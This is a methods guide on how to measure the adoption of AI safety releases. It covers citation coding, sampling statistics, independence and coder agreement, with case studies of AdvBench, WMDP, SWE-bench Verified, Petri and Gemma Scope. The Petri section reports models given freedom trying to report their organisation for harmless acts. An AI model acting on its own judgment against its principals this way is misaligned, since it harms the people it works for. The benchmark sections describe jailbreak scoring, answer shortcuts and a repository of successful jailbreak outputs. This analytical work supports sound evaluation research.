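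| Used as a baseline | The authors compare their own method or artifact with the release | The authors copy the release's score from the original paper | Baseline, but not substantive, because they ran nothing |
| Run unchanged | The authors get a result from the artifact as released | A team compresses a checkpoint to fit a cheaper graphics card | Run unchanged, unless the team is studying compression |
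| Modified or retrained | The authors change the code, data or weights | Kane and colleagues trained a small fraction of the weights of AuditBench models | Modified, even though the training was part of their test |
| Audited for faults | The authors report whether the artifact works or measures what it should | A team tests 100 benchmarks and reports only how many failed | Audited if the team's data show how this benchmark did, otherwise mentioned only |
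| Replaced by something better | The authors offer a substitute and show that it does the artifact's job better | A new detector beats the released one on a single narrow test | Baseline, because one narrow test doesn't cover the whole job |

The "modified" class borrows from the annotator instructions in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which count a model as derived if its makers trained, quantized or merged another model's weights. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. That rule suits a family tree of models, but in a study of use it would group people who only compressed a model to fit a small graphics card with people who retrained it. The table therefore treats compression differently. Coders should still note it, since it could weaken a planted behaviour.

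*MasterSet* (2026), a benchmark for recommending citations, has some useful rules for excluding citations as baselines. A citation doesn't qualify if it appears only in the introduction or related work, if the citing paper uses the cited method but doesn't compare its own method against it, or if the comparison comes from other papers.

A paper can fit two classes, for example if a team retrains a checkpoint and finds a fault in it. The coder should choose the class that the paper's main result depends on and record the other as secondary. Papers in the last four classes normally count as substantive use, and baselines count if the authors ran the artifact themselves. Audits and replacements belong in the total even when they reflect badly on the release, but the assessor should report them separately so that nobody reads the total as a count of satisfied users.

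### Language models as coders

Researchers have been training programs to sort citations by purpose for about two decades. Two standard datasets are SciCite, which has about 11,000 citations in three classes (background, method and comparison of results), and ACL-ARC, which has 2,000 in six, including "uses", "extends" and "compares or contrasts". *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve small and medium open language models on both. It used F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the program finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns one. With prompting alone, the best setups scored about 78 on SciCite and 60 to 65 on ACL-ARC. Newer models probably do better. The lower scores on ACL-ARC suggest that finer distinctions are harder, though the datasets differ in other ways too. Neither dataset has separate classes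 for papers that run an artifact and papers that copy its published score.

Semantic Scholar also uses an algorithm to label some citations "highly influential", based on signals such as how often a paper mentions the cited work. But a paper can mention a benchmark ten times while arguing against its use, or name a checkpoint only once despite depending on it. Assessors can use the label to decide what to read first, but they shouldn't rely on it to count uses.

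Two larger studies focus on use itself. Trišović and colleagues sorted citations to foundation models (large pretrained models that others adapt) in 522,248 papers, with classes for background, use without changing the weights, and customization. Over the last five years of their data, a plain citation count overestimated adoption by 160%, meaning that about 260 papers cited a model for every 100 that used or customized one. Uncorrected labels from a language model overestimated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%.

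Trišović's 2026 study used GPT-4.1-mini to classify citations, giving it three sentences of context for each. The model wrongly marked 6.0% of background sentences as use and caught only 57.6% of the sentences that did describe use. A paper counted as a user if at least one of its sentences was marked as use, so a paper with many citations had many chances to be misclassified. If the errors were independent, a paper with ten background citations and no actual use would have a 46% chance of being counted as a user (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Trišović corrected for this statistically and arrived at 22,504 users among 108,514 citing papers.

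These error rates distort the count most when few papers use the release. Suppose 400 papers cite a release, each in one sentence, and 96 of them use it and say so in that sentence. A coder with these error rates would catch about 55 of the 96 and wrongly add about 18 of the other 304, for a total of 73 or 74. If only 20 papers used the release, the coder would catch about 12 and wrongly add about 23, for a total of about 34, which is 70% too high. This may partly explain why customization, the rarer activity, was overestimated more in the 2025 study.

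An assessor who knows the error rates can correct the total by subtracting the expected false positives (6% of 400, or 24) and dividing by the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.576 − 0.06). For a total of 73.5, this gives 96. The rates have to come from hand-coded papers about this release, since an artifact with an ambiguous name will produce different errors. With only a few hundred papers, it is usually simpler to hand-code a random sample and use the language model to find the relevant passages.

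### Estimating the total from a sample

Suppose again that the search finds 400 citing papers. The assessor numbers them, draws 100 at random and reads those. The draw has to be random because the first 100 results in an index are usually the most cited or the newest. If 24 of the 100 are substantive uses, the best estimate for all 400 is 96.

A different sample would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty, and it works well for small samples and low percentages. With a share *p* in a sample of *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

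(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.24 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 17% to 33%, or 67 to 133 of the 400 papers. This interval is slightly too wide, because the formula assumes a very large population and the assessor has read a quarter of this one. Adjusting for that narrows it to about 70 to 128 papers.

If 15 of the 24 uses are independent, the assessor should calculate the interval from the full sample, using 15 out of 100. This gives about 9% to 23%, or 37 to 93 papers. Multiplying each end of the first interval by 15/24 gives 42 to 83, which is too narrow because it ignores the sampling uncertainty in the 15/24.

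Neither interval allows for users who never cited the release, but the other searches give a rough idea of how many there are. If searching for the repository identifier turns up 20 papers that used the artifact, and 16 of them are among the 400, the citation search found about 80% of these users. Dividing 96 by 0.8 raises the estimate to 120. The true number may be higher, since authors who print the full identifier are probably more careful about citing.

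### Judging independence

A paper doesn't count as independent if it shares authors, employers or supervisors with the release, because people who know the makers can get help with the code, hear which settings work and have reasons to judge the release favorably. Strangers have only what was released, so if they get a result from it, that is better evidence that the release works without its makers' help.

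AI safety is a small field, and its researchers move often between a few companies, university groups and training programmes. Comparing author lists catches only the most obvious overlaps. For each substantive use in the sample, the assessor should check:

1. whether any author also worked on the release, including people credited in its repository but not on its paper;
2. where the authors of both worked at the time, according to the papers and not their current web pages;
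3. who supervised them, which for students and trainees usually means looking at acknowledgements, theses and programme websites;
4. whether the users thank the makers for early access or help.

GitHub account names don't help much with the first check. Alrashedy and Binjahlan note that researchers often stay anonymous during review by publishing a repository from an account named after the tool, and later answer questions from a personal account.

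Training programmes often produce hard cases. At MATS, for example, each participant works with a mentor. If the same mentor supervised both the release and the later study, the study isn't independent, even if no author appears on both papers. If the two papers came from participants in the same cohort who had different mentors and employers, the later study is independent under the definition. The participants may still have been in close contact, so the assessor should report such cases on a separate line. Studies that had help from the makers, as in the fourth check, should also have their own line.

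Large employers create the opposite problem. Two people at Google may never have met, and the definition still rules them out. It is better to apply the definition as written and report how many more papers would count if it excluded only people on the same team. The choice hardly matters if the total rises from 15 to 17, but readers need to see both numbers if it rises to 22.

The number of separate groups behind the papers also matters. Fifteen independent papers could come from fifteen groups or from three that publish a lot, and in the second case the release has convinced far fewer people.

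### Agreement between coders

Two people should code the sample without seeing each other's answers. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when most papers fall into one class. Suppose that each coder marks 24 of the 100 papers as substantive, and they agree that 19 are substantive and 71 are not, which is 90% agreement. If each had picked 24 papers at random, they would still have agreed on about 64% of the papers (0.24² + 0.76²). Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.635) ÷ (1 − 0.635), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

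Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues used a procedure worth copying. Four of them coded the same 30 files, compared answers and repeated this until kappa was above 0.8, after which one person coded the rest. They also published the cases they disagreed on. For a small safety release, 30 papers is rather few. If each of two coders marks about seven of them as substantive, two disagreements give a kappa of about 0.81 and three give about 0.73, so whether they pass 0.8 can depend on a single paper. With a sample of 100, both coders can read every paper.

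A high kappa also doesn't show that a language model's labels are right. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) used GPT-5.4-mini to label 40,000 citations by whether they mentioned using the cited paper's data, then trained a smaller model on those labels. Two authors checked 200 of the results by hand, and their agreement with each other gave a kappa of 0.89. To judge the model, readers also need to know how often it agreed with the two authors, and in which direction it erred.

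The assessor should give kappa separately for the six classes, for substantive use and for independence, because coders who agree on one may not agree on another. A table of the original disagreements is even more informative. If eight of ten are between "baseline" and "run unchanged", the total number of substantive uses may barely change, but it could change by a third if they are between "mentioned only" and "run unchanged". The coders can then settle each case by discussion or ask a third person, but they should report the kappa from before they talked.

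## Benchmarks and evaluation suites

A paper that runs a benchmark counts as substantive use even if the benchmark is faulty. Counting these papers doesn't show what the scores measure or whether readers can compare them across papers, and what anyone learned depends on both.

A few benchmarks also get most of the use. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They found that only a small fraction of these datasets appear in the publications that accompany new models and in popular benchmarks. Developers who want to compare a new model with older ones need to use the same tests, so benchmarks that are widely used early probably tend to gain more users whether or not they are the best tests, and a good benchmark may have few users because it came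 late.

Researchers also reuse old datasets to build new ones. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. People who use a derived dataset inherit any faults in its source that its makers didn't remove.

### Which safety benchmarks people adopt

In a March 2026 study, Chu and colleagues examined which factors correlate with a safety benchmark's popularity. They searched for benchmark papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that sound correct). The search covered the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 1 November 2024 and found 31 papers. For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same topics.

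Two programs, Pylint and Radon, scored the code without running it (static analysis). Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, also separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, giving up if they hadn't succeeded after four hours. The manual work took over 220 person-hours. When the two researchers got different results, the team kept the better one, so the results are probably generous.

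The study's best-known figure is that 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. That is a share of all 31 papers, including seven that had no code to run. Judging by the percentages, 12 of the 24 benchmarks with code, or half, ran as released, nine ran after repairs and three never ran. But it took about two hours on average to get an example script to run and finish. When the team surveyed 42 safety researchers, 32 said they typically spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable, so some of them would presumably give up on a benchmark that works.

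The typical benchmark drew more GitHub stars than the typical paper in the comparison group, but not significantly more citations. Cliff's delta for stars was 0.35, which means that in a random pairing of a benchmark repository with one from the comparison group, the benchmark is 35 percentage points more likely to have more stars than to have fewer. But the comparison repositories had about 55 more stars on average, presumably because a few very popular ones raised the mean. An assessor who reports that a benchmark has "above-average" stars should therefore say whether that refers to the mean or the median.

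Among the benchmarks, stars per day and citations per day had a rank correlation of 0.47, so one accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The correlation is close to the 0.43 that Ahmed and colleagues found for software engineering artifacts, though they calculated theirs differently.

A benchmark's citations correlated most strongly with the prominence of its authors. A researcher has an h-index of at least 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The highest h-index among a benchmark's authors had a correlation of 0.73 with its citation count and 0.71 with its citations per day. Comparisons of benchmarks by citations should therefore account for who wrote them.

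Papers with working code were also cited more than papers that released no accessible code. The study found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks that ran and benchmarks that didn't, or between those that ran as released and those that needed repairs. Because only three benchmarks never ran, the study had little chance of finding a difference between them and the rest. It doesn't show that people prefer working code to broken code, although that would be unsurprising.

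None of the measures of code quality correlated significantly with adoption, but the team could easily have missed a modest preference for well-written code. With 27 repositories, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, and considerably more after the team's correction for running many tests.

All of these results are correlations. Chu and colleagues point out that prominent authors may attract attention, do better work, or both. Teams that release working code may likewise differ from other teams in money, time or care. The study therefore doesn't show that repairing a benchmark's code would bring it users.

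### When "used benchmark X" means different things

If a benchmark doesn't run as released, its users have to repair it, and each may repair it differently. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. Six of the 21 had problems as a result. Four used the old commands without stating which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work.

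One tester fixed these problems by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote extra code to make the old commands work or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks to run. If each had published results on the same benchmark, readers wouldn't have known that the code differed. Chu and colleagues don't report whether the repairs changed any scores. They cite a user's report that different versions of the library can give quite different responses to the same prompt, so the repairs could have changed scores by an unknown amount.

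Scoring rules probably do more damage. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that they often scored success in different ways. The most common method was to search the response for keywords, for instance by counting any answer without a stock refusal as a success. This method was also the most error-prone, since a response can contain no refusal phrases and still be useless.

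Huang and colleagues wrote a list of required points for each question and had a model check which of them an answer contained. Some jailbreak methods were reported to succeed over 90% of the time on existing benchmarks, but the best of the ten they tested scored only about 30%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the team also changed the questions and because their score is the average share of required points in the answers, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A method that always produced a third of the required content would score 33%, even if a yes-or-no judge counted every answer as a success. The drop still shows how much a result can depend on the scoring.

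For each paper in the sample, the coder should record which tasks the authors ran, which version of the code they used, whether they repaired it, and how they scored the answers. If twenty papers used a benchmark in twelve incompatible ways, it has been used twenty times, but the papers' results can't all be compared, and making results comparable is the main reason to make a benchmark.

### AdvBench

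AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is a list of 520 short harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a model refuses. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted over 5,700 papers on Google Scholar that cite AdvBench, HarmBench (a later dataset), or their main derivatives, but they gave no separate figure for AdvBench. Counting citations of the original AdvBench paper wouldn't provide that figure either, because the paper also introduced a well-known jailbreak method and many people cite it for that. Huang and colleagues, for example, cite it for the method but credit the dataset to a paper by Chen and others.

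Golchin and Wetter looked for duplicates in AdvBench by measuring how similar each prompt was to every other prompt. Over 45% of the prompts were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. They ran the same test on an equal number of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the GSM8K problems had no close match, compared with only about 11% of the AdvBench prompts.

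The comparison at 0.85 similarity is probably somewhat unfair, because AdvBench prompts are short and many share stock phrases, so two prompts can look alike even if they ask for different things. The near-copies at 0.99 are hard to dismiss. Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing models, so they have some incentive to find fault with free datasets. But AdvBench is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

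Near-duplicate prompts make results look more precise than they are. Suppose that a list of 520 prompts consists of 104 requests, each worded in five nearly identical ways, and that a model treats all five alike. If an attack succeeds on 10% of the prompts, the usual formula for 520 independent prompts gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. But the list has only 104 independent requests, so the correct margin is 5.8 points, and two attacks that seem clearly different under the smaller margin could be equally effective.

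Golchin and Wetter also object that the prompts rely heavily on openly alarming words like "steal" and phrases like "without getting caught", which people with bad intentions would rarely use. A model can learn to refuse such words without getting any better at recognising harmful requests. A year earlier, Huang and colleagues had found other defects when they reviewed about 18,000 answers to questions from AdvBench and five other datasets. Some questions were too vague to have a definite answer, and models answered others without any jailbreak. They also mention that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench. An attack that did nothing would therefore seem to work on about 40% of the prompts if it were tested on that model.

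People have kept using AdvBench anyway. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026) uses all 520 prompts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) uses a 50-prompt subset for most of its experiments. Its detailed analysis focuses on a Llama 2 model on which the attack succeeded 14% of the time under normal conditions. If that was 7 of 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 26%. A small subset can leave out the duplicates, but having so few prompts makes the measured success rate imprecise.

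The August paper sensibly repeated one set of experiments on two other datasets. One of these was *JailbreakBench* (2024), whose documentation lists Zou and colleagues among its sources, so AdvBench and JailbreakBench are not fully independent tests. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are other common successors to AdvBench, but none of the three has fully replaced it. HarmBench also has duplicates, though far fewer than AdvBench. At the 0.85 threshold, 16% of HarmBench prompts had a close match, compared with 3.5% for an equal number of GSM8K problems.

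The documentation for JailbreakBench describes testing a defence only against existing attacks, such as the jailbreak prompts supplied with the benchmark, as an unsuitable use. A proper test has to include attacks adapted to the defence. An assessor can check each use of a benchmark against this kind of statement, and a study that ignores it is little evidence of the benchmark's value.

Some of the interest in a safety benchmark may not be for research. In the repository that holds JailbreakBench's attack results, Chu and colleagues found 940 responses marked as successful jailbreaks, including complete phishing instructions, with no warning attached. That repository had 68 stars and 8 forks, and the main JailbreakBench repository had about 366 stars and 59 forks. These counts don't distinguish people who wanted to study the harmful text from those who wanted to use it.

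### WMDP

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers use it to test whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, or kept the model from learning it. If the method works, the score should fall towards 25%, the expected score from guessing randomly among four options.

WMDP came out in March 2024. That October, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported that the longest answer was correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, and that answers such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time. A model that knew no biology could therefore score well above 25% by favoring these answers.

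*Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, tested this more thoroughly by giving three models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the correct answer for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, or 31.8%. If the models had guessed at random and independently, this would have happened for about 20 questions (1,273 × 0.25³). They may not have guessed independently, but even if all three had always made the same random guess, the expected number would have been only 318. One model's training data ended before WMDP was released, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers.

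These shortcuts can make a successful method look like a partial failure. Suppose a method removes all of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves its ability to guess. The model might still answer the 405 shortcut questions correctly, along with a quarter of the other 868, for a score of about 49%. Conversely, a method that only made the model worse at guessing would lower its score and seem to have removed knowledge.

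The cyber questions seem to have a similar problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 21 questions on which an attack meant to restore removed knowledge raised the model's accuracy. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of them (52%), compared with one of the remaining seven (14%). These are too few questions to prove much, but the attack may partly have restored the model's ability to guess. Some questions also give away their answers. One asks what the "-max_len" setting of a testing tool does, and the answer is that it sets a maximum length.

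However, a correct answer without the question isn't always a sign of a fault. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning in this situation and found that they sometimes worked out what the question must have been and then answered it, which can take real knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test, in which three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the models answer correctly and their guess doesn't match the real question. Some of the 405 biology questions would probably pass this test, in which case *Deep Ignorance* removed more questions than necessary.

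The team released the remaining 868 questions as WMDP-Bio Robust, a repaired version that covers only biology. The paper with the cyber analysis appeared in September 2025, eleven months after the warning about the biology questions, so WMDP stayed in use well after people knew of the problem.

Heavy use helped expose the fault, since the people who reported it were using WMDP to test their own methods. But they reported it in appendices to papers on other subjects. An assessor who reads only abstracts and main results would probably classify all three papers as ordinary uses and miss the most important evidence about the benchmark's validity. Searching the appendices for the benchmark's name and words like "guess", "shortcut" or "error" takes a few minutes per paper.

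### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A benchmark without duplicates or shortcuts can still measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and co-authors, tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply reflect a model's general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

The calculation begins with a table of many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning. The analyst puts these scores on a common scale and uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For a model *m*, the capabilities score is

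*C*ₘ = *w*₁*z*ₘ₁ + *w*₂*z*ₘ₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₘₖ,

where *z*ₘⱼ is the model's standardised score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The analyst then ranks the models by *C* and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark puts the models in almost the same order as the capability benchmarks do.

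About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including those for alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed sets of adversarial inputs. Correlations were fairly low for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. They were negative for sycophancy and weaponization risk (which WMDP covers), so more capable models tended to do worse in those areas.

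If a popular benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for about 81% of the variation in its rankings. A thousand papers might use it and report steady progress, even though most of that progress came from larger models that their developers would have trained anyway. That reuse would provide little evidence about which safety methods work.

A valid benchmark can correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really be more truthful, for example, and a valid test of truthfulness should then detect it. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The correlation also depends on which models are tested. If they have all had similar safety training, they may differ mainly in capability, and the results would reveal little about whether the benchmark can detect better safety training.

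Given these limits, an assessor could count papers that use the benchmark separately according to what they compare. If a paper compares two versions of the same model, one with a new safety method and one without, general capability is roughly constant and the benchmark may still be informative. If a paper compares a developer's current model with last year's, the difference in scores could be mostly due to capability. The analysis also dates from July 2024, so anyone relying on a particular correlation should recalculate it with current models.

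### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability, not safety, but it is a good example of how long a benchmark can be heavily used before anyone counts its faults. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether it has fixed the problem. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

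The first SWE-bench came out in 2023 and had known faults. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers on each task, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. In March 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* showed that the tests could accept wrong solutions. The scoring ran only the test files that the original programmers had changed, so a model could break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Developers continued to report their models' scores on the benchmark after the paper came out.

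OpenAI published its audit on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't mention.

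The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, and faulty tasks are more common among those. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

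When the best models solved 30% of the tasks, the 82 faulty ones made little difference to the ranking. By the time of the audit, the best score was 80.9%, which left about 96 tasks unsolved. If no model could fairly pass the faulty tasks, the highest score a model could fairly get would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points higher, which left almost no further progress to measure. A benchmark can therefore be useful for a year and then stop being useful without any change to its tasks, so an assessor should say which period a verdict covers.

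Some models passed faulty tasks, apparently because the answers were in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. The tasks come from public projects that model developers use as training data. Wide discussion of the benchmark probably exposed models to the tasks further, which would mean that its popularity made it less valid.

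Scores from different developers were never strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks didn't run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI uses 484. These differences seem to matter very little, since leaving out Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The software around the model matters more, and scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own setup in February 2026.

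OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A mostly automated review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best models had already reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, but some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. For an assessor, a successor benchmark's popularity or a large developer's recommendation is therefore no substitute for checking a sample of its tasks.

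### Inspect and Petri

Evaluation suites are harder to judge than benchmarks because researchers often use them as general-purpose tools, when several other packages would work equally well. In other studies, the suite's prompts or scoring determine the findings. The coder can distinguish these cases by asking whether the result would have been the same with a different suite.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is mostly infrastructure for running evaluations. Epoch AI uses Inspect's text-editing tool when it runs SWE-bench Verified, and a related package to run the benchmark with coding agents such as Claude Code. The tasks and tests come from SWE-bench, so Epoch AI could have obtained much the same scores with other software. Infrastructure can still be very valuable. If Inspect saves each of 300 research teams two weeks of programming, it saves about eleven and a half years of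 work in total. Evidence of that value would have to come from the teams' own estimates of the time they saved, not from the findings in their papers.

Petri is closer to the other kind. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditor model invents the situations and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, so Petri's users also use Inspect.

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it reported results for 14 models. It used 111 seed instructions and five models as both auditors and judges, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. Models given enough freedom sometimes tried to report their organisation for wrongdoing, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. This finding came from situations that Petri had created, and a different suite might well have missed it.

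The documented uses of the two suites are as follows:

| User | What they did | Role of the suite | Relation to its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Built Petri on Inspect | Plumbing | Separate, though the institute tests Anthropic's models |
| Epoch AI | Ran SWE-bench Verified with Inspect's tools | Plumbing | Separate |
| Anthropic | Compared 14 models with Petri | Source of findings | The makers |
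| UK AI Security Institute | Used a pre-release version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unclear from Anthropic's account | Separate, but with early access |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ran Petri on the AuditBench models | Source of evidence for their investigator | Team included people at Anthropic |

Anthropic also used its earlier auditing agents for the safety reports on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in a joint exercise with OpenAI. Anthropic's reliance on the approach is some evidence that it is useful, but not independent evidence. The institute's test comes closest to outside use in the table, and an assessor would have to read the institute's own report to learn whether Petri contributed to its conclusions.

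The technical setup used to run a model can affect its evaluation results. When Anthropic ran two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, through an outside service, OpenRouter, the models often failed to use the required format for calling tools, which made their audit results harder to interpret. A reader who saw only the scores might have attributed the difference to the models' character.

Petri's scores need care for other reasons. Anthropic says they are rarely meaningful as absolute numbers because they depend on the seeds, and it found slight evidence that some judge models rate models from their own family more favourably. It describes the seeds and scoring dimensions as examples and encourages people to change them, so two papers that used Petri may have little in common. If a team wrote its own seeds and scoring rules, most of the test's content is the team's work, and the coder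 should record Petri as plumbing.

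## Open sparse autoencoders

Researchers who run a benchmark usually assume that benchmarks are a sensible way to compare models. But many who load open sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are testing whether SAEs are useful, and several of the best-known results are negative.

### Inside an SAE

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an SAE by two equations. In slightly simpler notation, they are

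*f* = σ(*Ex* + *a*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *b*.

Here *x* is the activation, *f* is the list of feature weights and *x̂* is the reconstruction. *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder matrices, *a* and *b* are learned offsets, and each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The function σ, called JumpReLU, keeps each number that exceeds its feature's learned threshold and sets the rest to zero.

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over billions of activations:

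*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by *λ*, the penalty for each active feature.

Suppose that activations have two entries and that an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and every threshold is 4.5. For the activation (3.2, 4.1), the encoder computes 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2, and only the last passes its threshold. The decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), with a squared error of 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. Turning on the other two features instead would reproduce the activation exactly, but at the price of two features. Which is better depends on *λ*:

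| Active features | Squared error | Loss at *λ* = 0.001 | Loss at *λ* = 0.1 | Loss at *λ* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.05 | 27.05 | 27.05 | 27.05 |
| (0.6, 0.8) only | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 30.01 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 60 |

With a low sparsity penalty *λ*, the exact answer scores best. With a moderate penalty, the single feature does, and with a very high one, turning every feature off does. No single value of *λ* is correct, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs with different sparsity for each place in the model. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, *λ* = 0.0006 left about 50 features active at a time. Two papers that both used Gemma Scope may therefore have used quite different SAEs.

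The training loss doesn't measure what features mean, so people work that out afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one. In the example on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the phrase "I like cats" activates a feature for words related to cats. Lieberum and colleagues also measured how much worse Gemma predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, but they note that researchers don't agree on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Choosing the number of features also takes judgement, because wider SAEs reconstruct better but may use the extra features to split a general concept into narrow ones.

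### Why a full set was worth releasing

A well-equipped university group can afford to train one SAE. Lieberum and colleagues took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 features, using eight of Google's older TPU v3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about 24 hours. The group would also have to compute those activations and would need about 100 tebibytes to store them for one place in the 9B model.

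The main release of Gemma Scope is a full set of more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Producing them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of disk space. Researchers don't need a full set to study one layer, but they do need one to follow a computation from layer to layer. Competing methods, such as training a simple classifier on the activations, need much less computation, so their users depend far less on other people's releases.

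Before Gemma Scope, companies had trained many of the large SAEs on proprietary models that outsiders couldn't run. Open SAEs covered less. Joseph Bloom, who created SAELens, posted SAEs for GPT-2 Small and the first Gemma 2B. Later in 2024, He, Shu and colleagues released *Llama Scope*, which covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

### The two Gemma Scope suites

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
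|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers | All layers of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | All layers of every model |
| Features per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | Every model |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters in the SAEs | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

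The second suite took about five times as much storage as the first. It also has many more transcoders, which imitate the computation inside part of a layer, and crosscoders, which describe several layers with one set of features. McDougall and colleagues released only a few widths and sparsity levels for most layers. They released a wider range for four layers in each model, at depths of about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%.

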